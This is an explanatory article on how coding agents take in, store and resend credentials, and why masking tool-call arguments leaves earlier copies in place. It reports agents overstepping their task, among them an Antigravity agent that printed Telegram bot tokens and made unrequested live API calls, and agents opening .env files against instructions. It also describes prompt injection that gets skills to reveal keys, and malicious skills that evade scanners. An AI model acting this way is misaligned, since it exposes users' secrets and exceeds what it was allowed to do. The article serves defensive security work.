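# Containing credentials that coding agents have already been exposed to in prompts and logs

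## What a coding agent sees, keeps and passes on

A coding agent is a program that does software work by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. The work often requires credentials, which are values that prove the right to use a system, such as API keys (strings that a program presents to an online service), tokens, passwords and private keys. An agent that publishes a website needs a key for the hosting company, and an agent that submits code to GitHub needs a GitHub token.

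Credentials turn up in users' prompts, configuration files, command output and the settings that programs inherit. Once an agent has encountered one, copies of it tend to sit in several places. A common safeguard masks credentials in the commands that the model writes, but leaves every earlier copy in place. Finding those copies requires knowing how an agent works, and the mechanism is small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype, Ark, whose whole central loop takes 18 lines of code.

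### One cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex. The user asks in one sentence for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. Codex puts that sentence at the end of a much longer request, after general instructions for the model, a list of tools the model may call, a note on permissions, the current directory and the user's shell. It sends all this over the internet to the model provider. Codex can also attach its own credential in the request header, outside the text the model reads.

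The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the agent program to do something. Here, the call names the shell tool and supplies two values, called tool-call arguments: the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the directory to run it in. Codex, rather than the model, runs the command in a subprocess (a program launched by another program) on the user's machine and collects the output, called the tool result. Codex adds the call and the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The model may then return another tool call, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of calls before the model returns an ordinary reply, which ends the cycle.

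The subprocess has read the README from disk and passed its contents to Codex, which has sent them to the provider, even though nobody chose to upload the file. A key in the README would also have reached the provider.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so it needs the earlier conversation again each time. In January 2026, Bolin reported that Codex resent everything with each request, so the old prompt formed an exact prefix of the new one. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, report that most Codex traffic now runs over a connection that stays open. Codex sends only the new items, and OpenAI's server holds the earlier inputs and outputs in memory for as long as the connection lasts. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* offers the same arrangement. This makes little difference for a credential, because the model still reads a key that the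 user pasted into the first message at the hundredth step, unless the agent has shortened the conversation in between.

### Context, transcript and running programs

The context is the text that goes into the model at each step, including the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop* documentation, the standing instructions, tool definitions, conversation, tool inputs and tool outputs all accumulate in the context, and nothing resets between turns.

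The transcript is a separate, stored record of the session's prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the user's machine. Hermes Agent keeps its full message history in a database, according to Nous Research's *Session Storage*. OpenCode does the same. However, *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of agents' source code, lists five agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, that carry no memory from one session to the next.

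Running programs also hold data in their memory and environment. The subprocess environment is the set of named variables that a program receives from the program that starts it. For example, Hermes uses the variable `HERMES_HOME`, which is not a credential, to point to the directory of the current user profile. A subprocess that starts without it can fall back to the default profile and mix up the data of two profiles. Developers also pass credentials through environment variables, so a command can use a key that has never appeared in the conversation. The key normally disappears from memory when the program ends, but if the program prints it first, it becomes part of a tool result and enters the context and usually the transcript.

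A credential can be in one of these places and absent from the others, and it can also come back. When a user resumes an old session, the agent rebuilds the context from the transcript. Anthropic says this restores the full context of the earlier turns, including the files the agent read. The agent therefore sends a key from last week's session to the provider again, even though nobody has reopened the file that held it. Forking a session to try a different approach copies the history into a new session and leaves the original unchanged, so both transcripts then contain the key.

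A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. When a conversation nears the limit, the agent compacts it, replacing it with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes. Redoing that summary from the full record at every step would be too slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one summary of a session with 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep each summary and build the next one on it.

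It is hard to predict whether a credential will survive compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and said in advance that they would only ask whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing. Summaries evidently lose a great deal, but one key in a short conversation may be easier to keep than 15,000 list entries. Anthropic also says that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and important code snippets, both of which are likely places for a credential. When Codex uses OpenAI's compaction service, as Bolin describes, the result includes an encrypted item, so the user cannot check what it has kept.

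Compaction generally leaves the transcript alone. Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents keep the raw history in storage, and Hermes marks the old rows of its database as inactive without deleting them. Because compaction is meant to save space, it removes a credential from the context only by chance, and the value usually remains in the transcript.

### What a copy is worth

The harm a copied credential can cause depends on what someone can do with it and for how long.

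Many of these credentials are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines them as tokens that anyone who has one can use in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove anything else. API keys usually work the same way. OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket* page, for example, has developers send their key as a bearer credential and keep it on their own server.

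| Credential | What a copy allows | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Everything that the issuer lets the key do, such as reading the account's data or spending its money | Until the expiry date, if there is one, or until someone revokes the key |
| Password | Logging in as the owner, unless the system also demands a second proof | Until the owner changes it |
| Access token | Requests within a limited scope | Often briefly; one hour in Jones and Hardt's example |
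| Refresh token | Obtaining new access tokens, repeatedly | Until it expires, or the server revokes or replaces it |
| Private key | Signing or logging in as the owner; reading messages that others encrypted for that key | As long as any system accepts the matching public key; for old encrypted messages, indefinitely |

Access tokens and refresh tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without the account's password. *RFC 6749* (Hardt, 2012) describes an access token as representing a specific scope and duration of access. The program presents it to the service that holds the data. The program sends a refresh token only to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and uses it only to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

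The one-hour figure often understates how long an exposure lasts, because a server may return a refresh token along with the access token, as in the sample response that Jones and Hardt print. A command that prints such a response exposes both, so the lifetime that matters is the refresh token's. IETF's *RFC 9700*, the current guidance on OAuth security from the internet's main standards body, warns that an attacker who copies a refresh token and successfully replays it can obtain access tokens.

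Servers restrict the use of stolen refresh tokens. If a program can keep a secret of its own, the server accepts a refresh token only from the program that received it. For programs that cannot, including most software on a user's own machine, RFC 9700 requires the server either to tie the token cryptographically to one installation or to issue a new one at every use. If the server issues a new token each time and a thief and the rightful user both try the same one, the second attempt reveals the theft because that token has already been replaced. The server cannot determine which of them is the thief, so it cancels the live token as well, and the user has to authorise the program again.

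Unlike all of these, a private key never goes over the network in normal use. The program proves that it has the key by signing something with it, so an eavesdropper on the connection gets nothing reusable. But anyone who copies the key file can use the key, unless the file is encrypted with a passphrase.

### Exposure, misuse and containment

People often say that a key has "leaked" whether someone could have read it, has read it or has used it, so a separate term for each case is useful.

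- **Exposure** is a credential's arrival in a place where a party or program not meant to hold it can read it, whether or not anyone has.
- **Misuse** is the use of an exposed credential for something its owner did not authorise.
- **Containment** means limiting what an exposed credential can still do, and for whom.

The older internet security glossary RFC 2828, as extracted on a UMBC page, defines exposure as an act, the direct release of sensitive data to an unauthorised entity. The definition here describes a state, because with coding agents a value often ends up within someone's reach without any identifiable act of release. The owner seldom knows whether anyone has read it. GitHub's *Responding to security incidents* gives the same first advice for exposed credentials as for exploited ones, which is to revoke them so that the issuer or the accepting system refuses them from then on.

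Suppose a user pastes a payment service's key into a prompt, and the model provider deletes conversations after 30 days, the standard period in Anthropic's terms for commercial customers of Claude Code. The key is exposed as soon as the prompt arrives, because the provider was never meant to hold it. The agent's own key, sent to the same company in the request header, is not exposed, because the provider is supposed to receive it there. The payment key will probably never be misused. Deleting the conversation removes one place where someone could find the key, but it doesn't contain the exposure, because the payment service still accepts the key from its owner or anyone who copied it before the deletion.

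Making a key file readable only by its owner doesn't normally keep the key from a coding agent, because the agent normally runs under the owner's account. This restriction mostly kept keys safe before coding agents, since the operating system blocks programs running under other accounts. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command the user could. If the owner did not mean the agent to have the key, and nothing else blocks access, the key counts as exposed as soon as it and the agent are on the same machine, even if no command ever opens the file.

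This result is strict and covers many of the credentials on an ordinary developer's laptop, but it describes the mildest form of exposure. As long as no program has read the file and passed the value on, the owner can contain the problem by moving the file out of reach or by confining the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can use. According to Bolin, however, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

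A key in a public repository has been exposed, and there is very little hope of finding every copy. GitHub has a public interface that reports new commits, and GitGuardian's *Leaking secrets on GitHub* warns that people watch it for credentials. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem and has a reason to stress it, but whatever its motives, making the repository private, rewriting its history or deleting it does not remove copies that others have already taken. GitGuardian's *Leaks remediation* adds that the key may remain in forks, the copies of a project that other users keep under their own accounts.

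The owner of an exposed token can't undo the exposure, but can make every copy useless without finding any of them. All copies are the same string, and the system that accepts the token checks that string each time someone presents it, so revoking the token there disables every copy, including those nobody knows about. Since March 2026, anyone who finds one of several common types of GitHub token can submit it for revocation without logging in, even if it belongs to a stranger, and GitHub automatically revokes it if it is valid (GitHub, 2026). Revocation does not recover data that an intruder has already downloaded.

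## How credentials reach a coding agent

Organisations often give a coding agent its own account with limited rights. McDaniel (2026) points out in *AI Insider Threat* that this account covers only part of what the agent can do, because keys in settings files, logs and command-line sessions let it act as someone else. Keys reach the agent when users paste them into prompts, developers write them into its instruction files, the agent opens files that contain them, commands print them, or tool configurations store them.

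### Keys that users paste

Suppose a user asks an agent to publish a website, the hosting company rejects the request, and the user pastes in a key so the agent can try again. The key enters the context, and usually the transcript, as part of the user's message. The agent never had to open a file, so file permissions, ignore files and sandboxes don't prevent the exposure.

Users mostly paste credentials that fit on one line, such as API keys, access tokens, passwords and database connection strings (addresses that contain a username and password). The pasted credential nearly always works, since a placeholder wouldn't have solved the user's problem.

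A pasted key can also outlast the session outside the transcript. If the agent puts the key in a command and the user permanently approves that command, Claude Code saves the command in a settings file, as The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes. Some agents also save facts for later sessions in a memory file. Radware's *The New .env*, a study of credentials in files written for agents, found API keys under the heading that Google's Gemini uses for its saved memories. The user may have supplied such a key for a single task, but the agent then loads it every time it starts.

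### Instruction files

Most coding agents look for a file of standing instructions when a session begins. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, and Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. Developers use these files to explain how to build the project or which conventions to follow. The agent program copies the text into the context, so the model receives any key in the file before the user asks for anything.

Radware's search repeatedly turned up notes that explained how to fix an "API key invalid" error by showing the placeholder, marked as wrong, and then the author's real Gemini key, marked as right. The authors wanted to help the agent avoid a common mistake, but they published working keys.

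Radware collected about 100,000 instruction files from about 45,000 public GitHub repositories. A deliberately loose pattern search found 24,441 files containing something that resembled a credential. A small Claude model then sorted the matches into real credentials for outside services, real but low-value ones (such as passwords for a test database on the developer's own machine), and false alarms. Radware's researchers checked 210 of the model's classifications by hand. About 88% of those in the most serious class were correct, and none of the 120 they checked that the model had labeled false alarms was a real credential. They then reviewed everything the model had marked as real and removed the remaining errors.

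That left about 100 credentials for outside services and about 300 low-value ones. They were in 381 repositories with 354 different owners, so the leaks were mostly independent mistakes rather than copies of one bad template.

Radware's headline rate of about 0.7% is for files named `AGENT.md` and includes the low-value credentials, which make up 75 of the 99 finds in that file type. For credentials that work on outside services, the rate is about 0.17% (24 in 14,289 files). `GEMINI.md` has the highest rate for these credentials, at about 0.21% (62 in 29,609 files). The study gives no rate for `CLAUDE.md` or the widely used `AGENTS.md` because neither is among the nine file types in its sample.

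Google API keys were the most common credentials found. Others included OpenAI keys, keys for payment and email services, Telegram bot tokens, and connection strings for live databases. Radware tested credentials when the issuer offered a free and harmless way to do so. Of those that gave a definite result, 60% still worked.

People seem to have typed most of these credentials themselves. Radware traced each one to the commit (the saved change) that introduced it, and only 10% to 16% of those commits carried any sign of an AI author. This test is rough, since a developer can commit an agent's work without leaving such a sign. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key did not appear in any of the project's other documentation. Developers who knew to keep keys out of a README evidently treated the agent's file as a private note. Radware sells a product that monitors agents for sensitive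 data, so it has an interest in the problem, but its counts are modest and it describes its checks in some detail.

### Files the agent opens while exploring

An agent that receives a vague request usually starts by listing the project's files, searching for relevant words and opening whatever looks useful. One of the files it opens is often `.env`, a plain text file of named settings that an application loads as environment variables when it starts. The agent can learn from it which database and outside services the application uses, and the file often also contains their passwords and keys.

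An agent that reads project files can find the credentials the application needs to run, such as database passwords, API keys, bot tokens and the secrets web servers use to sign login sessions. Many developers keep production credentials in `.env` because some services offer no separate test account. Outside the project folder, an agent may find cloud keys in `.aws/credentials` or private keys in `.ssh`. Private keys are normally stored in files and are too long to paste comfortably, so an agent is most likely to get them by reading those files.

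Developers' machines hold many credentials. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a software supply-chain attack, and found 33,185 distinct secrets, nearly five per machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers, and the attack did not involve manipulating an agent. But an agent with file access on those machines could have read many of the same secrets.

In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) ran a small test of how readily agents open such files, placing realistic fake credentials in six open-source projects and logging everything that Claude Code and Codex sent to their model providers. When the prompt asked for help setting up the project, every agent sent at least one credential from every project on every run. The agents sent fewer when asked for a small new feature. The test illustrates the behaviour but doesn't give a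 usable rate for current agents, because the models date from 2025 and Roleke's company sells a gateway that intercepts credentials.

The agent program may also load `.env` before the model requests it. Knostic, a security company, guesses from Claude Code's behaviour that it probably does this through a common software package. Loading the file this way would put its values in the agent's environment, where programs the agent starts could inherit them, but not necessarily in the model's context.

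In the summer of 2026, a user posting as neyzo described asking Google's coding agent Antigravity for a narrow repair to a Telegram bot. The agent was to fix some garbled text, change three button labels, add tests, leave the live service paused and send any test message to one internal address. According to the forum post, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, the agent read `.env`, printed the bot tokens in the terminal, used them to make real requests to Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats. The user stopped the session and began rotating the tokens (issuing new ones and revoking the old).

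The agent saw and misused the tokens within a single session, with no outside attacker. A Telegram bot token is a bearer token, so the agent needed no further permission from Telegram to use it. It also didn't have to wait for the user's approval, because the user had set Antigravity to "Always Accept". Running the bot did not require printing the tokens, since the bot could have loaded them from `.env` without showing them to the model.

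The account is unconfirmed. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the incident's stated date was still about a week away, and someone else could not reproduce the behaviour with a similar setup. Still, each step the user described is an ordinary agent action: reading a file, running a script, and sending a web request.

### Commands, logs and error messages

A program normally prints its results to a channel called standard output and its errors to another called standard error. Both go into the tool result, along with any credentials they contain, even if the model ran the program to get something else.

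Many ordinary commands can expose credentials to a coding agent. `env` prints every environment variable and its value. `git remote -v` lists the addresses where a project's code is stored, including any tokens a developer has embedded in them. A database program that fails to connect may print the whole connection string, including the password, in its error message.

Output can contain credentials that were never in a file, such as the access and refresh tokens a program receives when it logs in to a service. Keeping credentials in a secure store doesn't prevent them from appearing in output. GitGuardian notes that agents sometimes write code that correctly retrieves a secret and then add a debugging statement that prints it.

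*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported such a case in November 2026. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. According to its own later account, the assistant leaked production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. An agent's account is weaker evidence than a log of the commands it ran, because a model can misdescribe what it did. TechRadar also tagged the article with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, which may have supplied the story.

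An agent that lacks one setting can run `env` to print every environment variable, and the answer is probably among them. It would usually be enough to check whether one named variable exists, which a command can do without printing any values.

### What the agent-skills study found

The best evidence on printed credentials comes from add-ons called skills, which are packages of written instructions, usually with scripts that the agent can run. These scripts often run on the user's machine with the agent's permissions, so they can read its environment variables and settings files without asking for each credential.

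Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the opening characters of common API keys. They then checked whether the instructions told the agent to do something with a credential, and whether the code passed one to a function that prints, saves or transmits data. This left 3,156 candidates.

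The researchers ran each candidate skill with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Each fake carried a marker unique to that skill, so they could trace it if it appeared in printed output, an unexpected file or network traffic. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three more times with hostile text planted in the material it processed, such as a web page instruction to output the API key. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in two of the ordinary runs or one of the hostile ones.

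Three of the researchers reviewed the remaining 1,427 skills. They judged 907 harmless because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the job. Of the rest, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 were malicious. These 520 affected skills made up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 issues, which the researchers sorted into ten patterns.

| Pattern | Typical form | Issues |
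|---|---|---|
| **Carelessness** | | **1,371** |
| Information exposure | Console logs, debug output, responses from services | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Keys written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 |
| Insecure storage | Credentials in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 |
| **Malice** | | **337** |
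| Remote exploitation | Hidden remote access to the machine | 176 |
| Defence evasion | Code disguised to get past scanners | 116 |
| Credential compromise | Theft of environment variables or SSH keys, often by deception | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | Keyloggers, or data sent to an attacker's address | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | Cryptocurrency mining | 4 |
| Persistence | Measures to keep an attacker's access open | 1 |

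Information exposure accounts for 1,007 of the 1,371 careless issues, which gives the paper's best-known figure of 73.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to debug logging. Information exposure from careless issues makes up about 59% of all 1,708 issues.

Developers have long used print statements to debug code, and on their own machines the output usually went no further than the screen. When an agent runs the code, it sends that output to the model. For example, one skill for Google Workspace printed the access token and refresh token it received at login. Anyone who could get instructions into the session, for instance through a web page the agent read, could then ask the model to repeat the tokens.

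How often skills leak in ordinary use is less clear. Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution. But by their own classification, 237 of the careless skills worked normally on ordinary tasks and exposed a credential only when they were given hostile text, which leaves 283 that leaked consistently without an attack. The two counts agree only if "normal execution" includes the hostile runs.

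Hardcoded credentials appeared in 107 skills and came from the skills' developers, not their users. About 30% were API keys, 25% were other tokens, and 20% were passwords and similar secrets. Around 72% of the cases showed signs of AI assistance in the project's history. This share was far higher than among the instruction files Radware studied, but those came from ordinary projects, whereas the marketplace is full of machine-written skills. After the researchers reported the problem, most developers removed the credentials from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks.

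In one of the rare artifact leaks, a skill for packaging Mac software wrote a 4,096-bit private key in plain text to `/tmp`, a folder that other accounts on the machine can usually read. Someone who copied the key could have signed software in the developer's name.

The 3.1% rate applies to one marketplace and counts every skill equally, however many people have installed it. The true rate for that marketplace is likely higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth, it could miss a credential that the code first copied into another variable, and each test run stopped after two minutes.

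### Tool-server configurations

Agents often connect to databases, issue trackers and other services through tool servers, which are programs that provide tools to the agent. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. A configuration file specifies how the agent program starts or reaches each server, and it often includes the credential the server needs.

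That credential doesn't have to enter the model's context. The agent program can read the configuration file and pass the key to the server, so that the context receives only tool descriptions and results. But the file is plain text, and if the connection fails and the user asks the agent to fix it, the agent will probably open the file and bring the key into the context.

GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. It partly blames quickstart guides that tell developers to paste credentials directly into these files. The count covers only public files, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is on private machines.

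API keys and database logins that reach an agent by this route often grant more access than the task requires. According to GitGuardian, common mistakes include granting administrator access where read-only access would do and sharing one configuration across several projects or people. Hiding an overly permissive key from the model doesn't reduce the access it grants, because the model can still delete a table through the tool server if the key allows it.

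### What ignore files and written instructions block

Listing a file in `.gitignore` does not stop an agent from reading it, though many developers expect it to. The list only tells Git which new files to leave out of its records. Some search programs, including ripgrep, skip these files by default. An agent's search may therefore miss `.env` and make it seem blocked, but the agent can still open the file by name.

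Endor Labs, a software security company, warns that an assistant can read a token in a file excluded by `.gitignore` and copy it into new code. The exclusion doesn't apply to the new code, so the next commit includes the token.

Some agents have their own ignore files. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses `.cursorignore` to keep files out of its index and away from its own file-reading features. According to Cursor's 2025 documentation, the block did not cover terminal commands or MCP tools, and Cursor could not guarantee complete protection. Knostic describes a customer whose Cursor agent tried to upload an unrelated local file, which contained an API key, to the cloud.

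Users can set read-deny rules that forbid Claude Code to read `.env` or a whole folder. The agent program enforces these rules, so they hold even when the model requests the file. According to Anthropic, the rules apply to Claude Code's built-in file tools but not to a script that opens the file itself. The model might write such a script while debugging, or run the application, which loads `.env` and may print part of it in an error message. Anthropic recommends using the sandbox to block every program the agent starts from reading the file.

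A model reads a written instruction such as "never open `.env`" along with the rest of its context and usually complies, but nothing prevents it from opening the file. In one of Roleke's tests, the prompt told the agents not to leak secrets and never to open `.env` or `.yml` configuration files, but some opened them partway through the task. In another, Claude sent more credentials when asked to set up the project "without leaking any secrets" than when asked only for help with setup, though with so few runs this difference may be chance. McDaniel also treats prompts as guidance and recommends sandboxes and hooks, which are fixed checks that the agent program runs whatever the model writes.

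Instructions are still useful for preventing accidents. Radware advises developers to tell the agent the name of the environment variable that contains a key, but leave out the value. The name is enough for the agent to write working code, and knowing it gives the agent less reason to search for the key.

A sandbox that hides `.env` from every program is much stronger, but the application under development usually needs that file to start, and the agent can't run tests that depend on the file. If the sandbox lets the application read it, the agent can get the contents by adding one print statement to the application's code.

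## Why filtering tool-call arguments leaves the credential in place

Written instructions and ignore files often fail to keep credentials away from a coding agent, so some agent programs also redact the text they handle, replacing each credential they find with a placeholder such as `***`. Tool-call arguments are a natural place to start, because users often see a command before it runs and notice the password in it. Filtering the arguments hides the password on the screen but usually leaves it in the conversation, in the transcript and at the model provider.

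### The argument

The case against relying on such a filter has two premises:

1. A filter changes only the data that passes through it.
2. A model can usually put a credential in an argument only after the credential has entered its context.

If both conditions hold, the filter masks the argument but leaves earlier copies of the credential untouched. Normally at least three such copies exist: one in the agent's memory, one on disk and one at the provider.

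Almost by definition, a redaction filter takes in text and returns altered text, without changing what the agent program stored or sent earlier. Someone could add a tool that cleans the saved transcript whenever the filter finds a password in a command, but that tool still couldn't remove the password from what the provider had already received.

The second premise depends on credentials being hard to guess. A model writes text from its training and its context. A key of 30 random letters and digits has about 6 × 10^53 possible values, so if the correct key appears in a command, the model has almost certainly copied it from the context. The key entered the context when a user pasted it, the agent opened a file containing it, or a program printed it.

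The quality of the filter doesn't matter here. One that caught every credential in every argument would leave the same earlier copies behind.

### When the argument holds the first copy

A credential in a tool-call argument has usually appeared earlier in a file or prompt, but there are exceptions. For example, when a user asks the agent to create a database account, the model may make up a password and write it into the command. Filtering the argument still leaves the provider with a copy, because the model generated the password on the provider's servers. The agent will probably also need the password again to put it in the application's settings.

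A model can also guess a password it hasn't read anywhere in the project, such as `postgres`, which many test databases accept. Masking such a password achieves little, since anyone else could guess it too.

Some agents hand part of a task to a subagent, a second model session with its own context. The main agent passes the instructions as a tool-call argument, which may be where the subagent first receives a credential. Filtering that argument can keep the credential out of the subagent's context, but it remains in the main agent's context.

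The most useful exception is a value that the tool layer inserts later. In the command `psql "$DATABASE_URL"`, the argument contains only a variable name, so a filter that checks the model's arguments finds no credential. The shell replaces the name with the database address, including the password, when the command runs.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) extends this idea to credentials the agent encounters while working. The program runs on the user's machine, between the agent and the provider, and replaces each credential it detects in outgoing text with a fake one in the same format. The model writes a command containing the fake, and SlotGuard swaps in the real value just before the command runs. The argument then contains the real credential, although the model has never received it. Masking that credential in a log of executed commands would protect one of very few copies. A credential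 broker can also keep the value from the agent program.

These designs work because the credential never enters the model's context. Filtering tool-call arguments can't remove a password that is already there.

### A ledger of copies

Suppose a user asks an agent why a sales report shows no orders for yesterday. The agent opens the project's database settings, which include the password `tulip-harbour-62`. The model then requests the command `PGPASSWORD='tulip-harbour-62' psql` followed by a query. `psql` is the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database, and it reads the password from the variable `PGPASSWORD`. The agent runs the command as written, and a filter masks the password in the agent's record of the call.

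| No. | Copy | How it arises | After the filter has run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings file | Already on disk | Unchanged |
| 2 | Tool result in the conversation | The agent reads the file | Unchanged |
| 3 | Tool result in the transcript | The agent saves the result | Unchanged |
| 4 | Model request at the provider | The agent sends the conversation | Unchanged |
| 5 | Model reply at the provider | The model writes the command | Unchanged |
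| 6 | Running command and its environment | The agent runs the command | Real value until the program ends |
| 7 | Tool call in the conversation | The agent adds the call | Masked |
| 8 | Tool call in the transcript | The agent saves the call | Masked |

The filter has masked two of the eight entries. When the command finishes, its copy normally disappears, leaving the first five. The provider's retention terms determine how long it keeps its two.

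The agent's next request contains the text of the settings file, including the real password, followed by the masked command. If the agent needs 30 more model calls and resends the conversation each time, it sends the password to the provider 30 more times. If the connection stays open, the agent doesn't have to resend the password because the provider's server holds it. Either way, the exposure continues until the session ends or compaction happens to remove the password.

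A stricter filter could mask the argument before the agent runs the command. That would remove the sixth copy, but the database would reject `***` as a password and the user would get no answer. The first five copies would remain.

An agent can also make new copies of a credential that is already in its context. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a set of security tests in which an agent first reads credentials for a legitimate reason, such as debugging a database connection. In a later task, the agent has to write the database host and the address of an online service to a new file, and it includes the live credentials too. An argument filter could block this new copy, because an agent usually writes a file through a tool call and passes the contents as an argument, but the old copy would remain in the context, available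 for the next request.

### How masking broke Hermes Agent

Masking a recorded argument can also stop an agent from working, as the developers of Hermes Agent found. Hermes records each message from the model. It includes that record in the conversation it sends back to the model at every step, and saves it in the session database for when a user resumes the session.

Hermes used to mask credentials in tool-call arguments as it built this record. The first database command ran with the real password. On the next turn, the model received its own command back as `PGPASSWORD='***' psql ...` and copied the placeholder into a new command, which failed. The developers recorded the fault as issue 43083. The copying is unsurprising, because the history showed a command in exactly that form succeeding.

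The developers now keep tool-call arguments verbatim in this record. Their tests turn redaction on and check that a database password and a bearer token remain unchanged.

Leaving tool-call arguments unmasked gives up little security. If the model can write a password into an argument, the password almost certainly appeared earlier in the conversation, and masking the argument doesn't remove that earlier copy. An unmasked argument adds one more copy to clean up, but it lets the agent keep working.

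A different kind of mask caused another Hermes fault, issue 35519. To help with debugging, Hermes kept the first and last few characters of a long token and removed the middle. When an agent read a configuration file through this filter and then wrote the file back, it replaced the real token with the shortened string, which the service rejected. For file contents, Hermes now inserts a marker that includes the word "redacted" and can't be mistaken for a token.

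### Display, storage and replay

Whether masking is harmless depends on what the agent program does with the text next. It may show the text to a person, store it, or replay it by sending it back to the model.

Masking credentials only for display is least likely to break anything. Hermes has a command, `hermes approvals suggest`, that searches past sessions for commands the user often approves and proposes rules to approve them automatically. According to Nous Research's *Security* page, it masks credentials in the examples it prints and in its machine-readable output, but the session database "still holds the command as it was executed". The tool also never turns masked text into an approval rule, and proposes a general class of command instead.

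Anthropic documents a Claude Code hook that can replace API keys in the model's replies as they appear on screen. The original text stays in the transcript and the model's context, and the hook doesn't alter tool results or the user's own text. Masking protects against someone looking over the user's shoulder or watching a shared screen, but a user who sees only placeholders could easily conclude that the key is gone.

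Storage is harder because some stored text returns to the agent's context. If only people read a diagnostic log, a developer can mask it without affecting the agent. But if the agent uses a transcript to resume sessions, masking it can cause the Hermes fault when a session resumes a week later. Even an ordinary log may return to the context. In another of the Claw-like agent tests, the agent's gateway logs every tool call unmasked. A user troubleshooting a problem asks the agent to read the log and list recent calls with their arguments, and the agent repeats the credentials in its reply. Masking that log as the gateway writes it would prevent this.

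For replay, the model must be able to use the placeholder. Xia and Park compared several kinds on 200 tasks with four models. With unmasked text, the models completed 93.5% to 100% of the tasks. With generic placeholders, every model completed 2.5%. With placeholders that gave the type of data and an identifier, which the test system could turn back into the real values, the models completed 20.5% to 38.5%. With SlotGuard's realistic substitutes, they completed 89.5% to 100%.

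Those filters replaced file paths and other private details as well as credentials, so the drop to 2.5% doesn't measure the effect of masking credentials alone. Xia and Park came closer to isolating that effect in a 12-task test, where removing only the realistic fake credentials from SlotGuard reduced the number of completed tasks from ten to six. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits what happened in Hermes.

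### A fault that argument redaction does fix

Redacting arguments is the right fix when a program leaks the arguments themselves. For example, dbt-mcp, the tool server for dbt, a program for preparing data in databases, lets an agent run dbt jobs and SQL queries. *PYSEC-2026-2441* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that the server logged the full arguments of every call, and logged them again if the call failed.

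The server always sent these entries to standard error. If file logging was on, it also wrote them in plain text to `dbt-mcp.log`, normally in the project's main folder, and never deleted old entries. The person who reported the fault ran the server's logging code with sample arguments containing a database password and an API key, and both appeared in the file.

The first premise supports filtering here, because the arguments pass through the logging code on their way to the file and a filter at that point prevents the extra copy. The password may well remain in the model's context, but the advisory is about the log.

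OSV lists two main repairs. One masks the two arguments most likely to contain sensitive data, the SQL query and a set of variables. The other logs only the names of the arguments, which is safer because a credential could turn up in an argument that the first repair doesn't mask. The suggested new log line for failed calls still prints the error message, which might repeat part of a query. NVIDIA's *agent tracing* documentation describes the more cautious approach in use, with records that contain the names and identifiers of tool calls but intentionally omit the arguments.

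The advisory rates the fault at 2.5 out of 10, partly because an attacker would need access to the machine. The fault affects every version of dbt-mcp before 1.17.1, which fixes it. The low score seems fair for one developer's laptop, but the same log could do more damage on a shared server or in a project folder that somebody later uploads.

### Five places for a filter

An agent program could check for credentials at several points, and a filter at one of them does not cover the others.

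| Position | What the filter can change | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Keys that the user pastes | Keys from files and command output |
| Tool result | Keys in files the agent opens and in what commands print | Pasted keys and keys in instruction files |
| Model request | Everything about to go to the provider | Local transcripts and logs; earlier requests |
| Tool-call argument | What the model passes to a tool | The context from which the model took the value |
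| Log | New log entries | The context, the transcript and the provider's copies |

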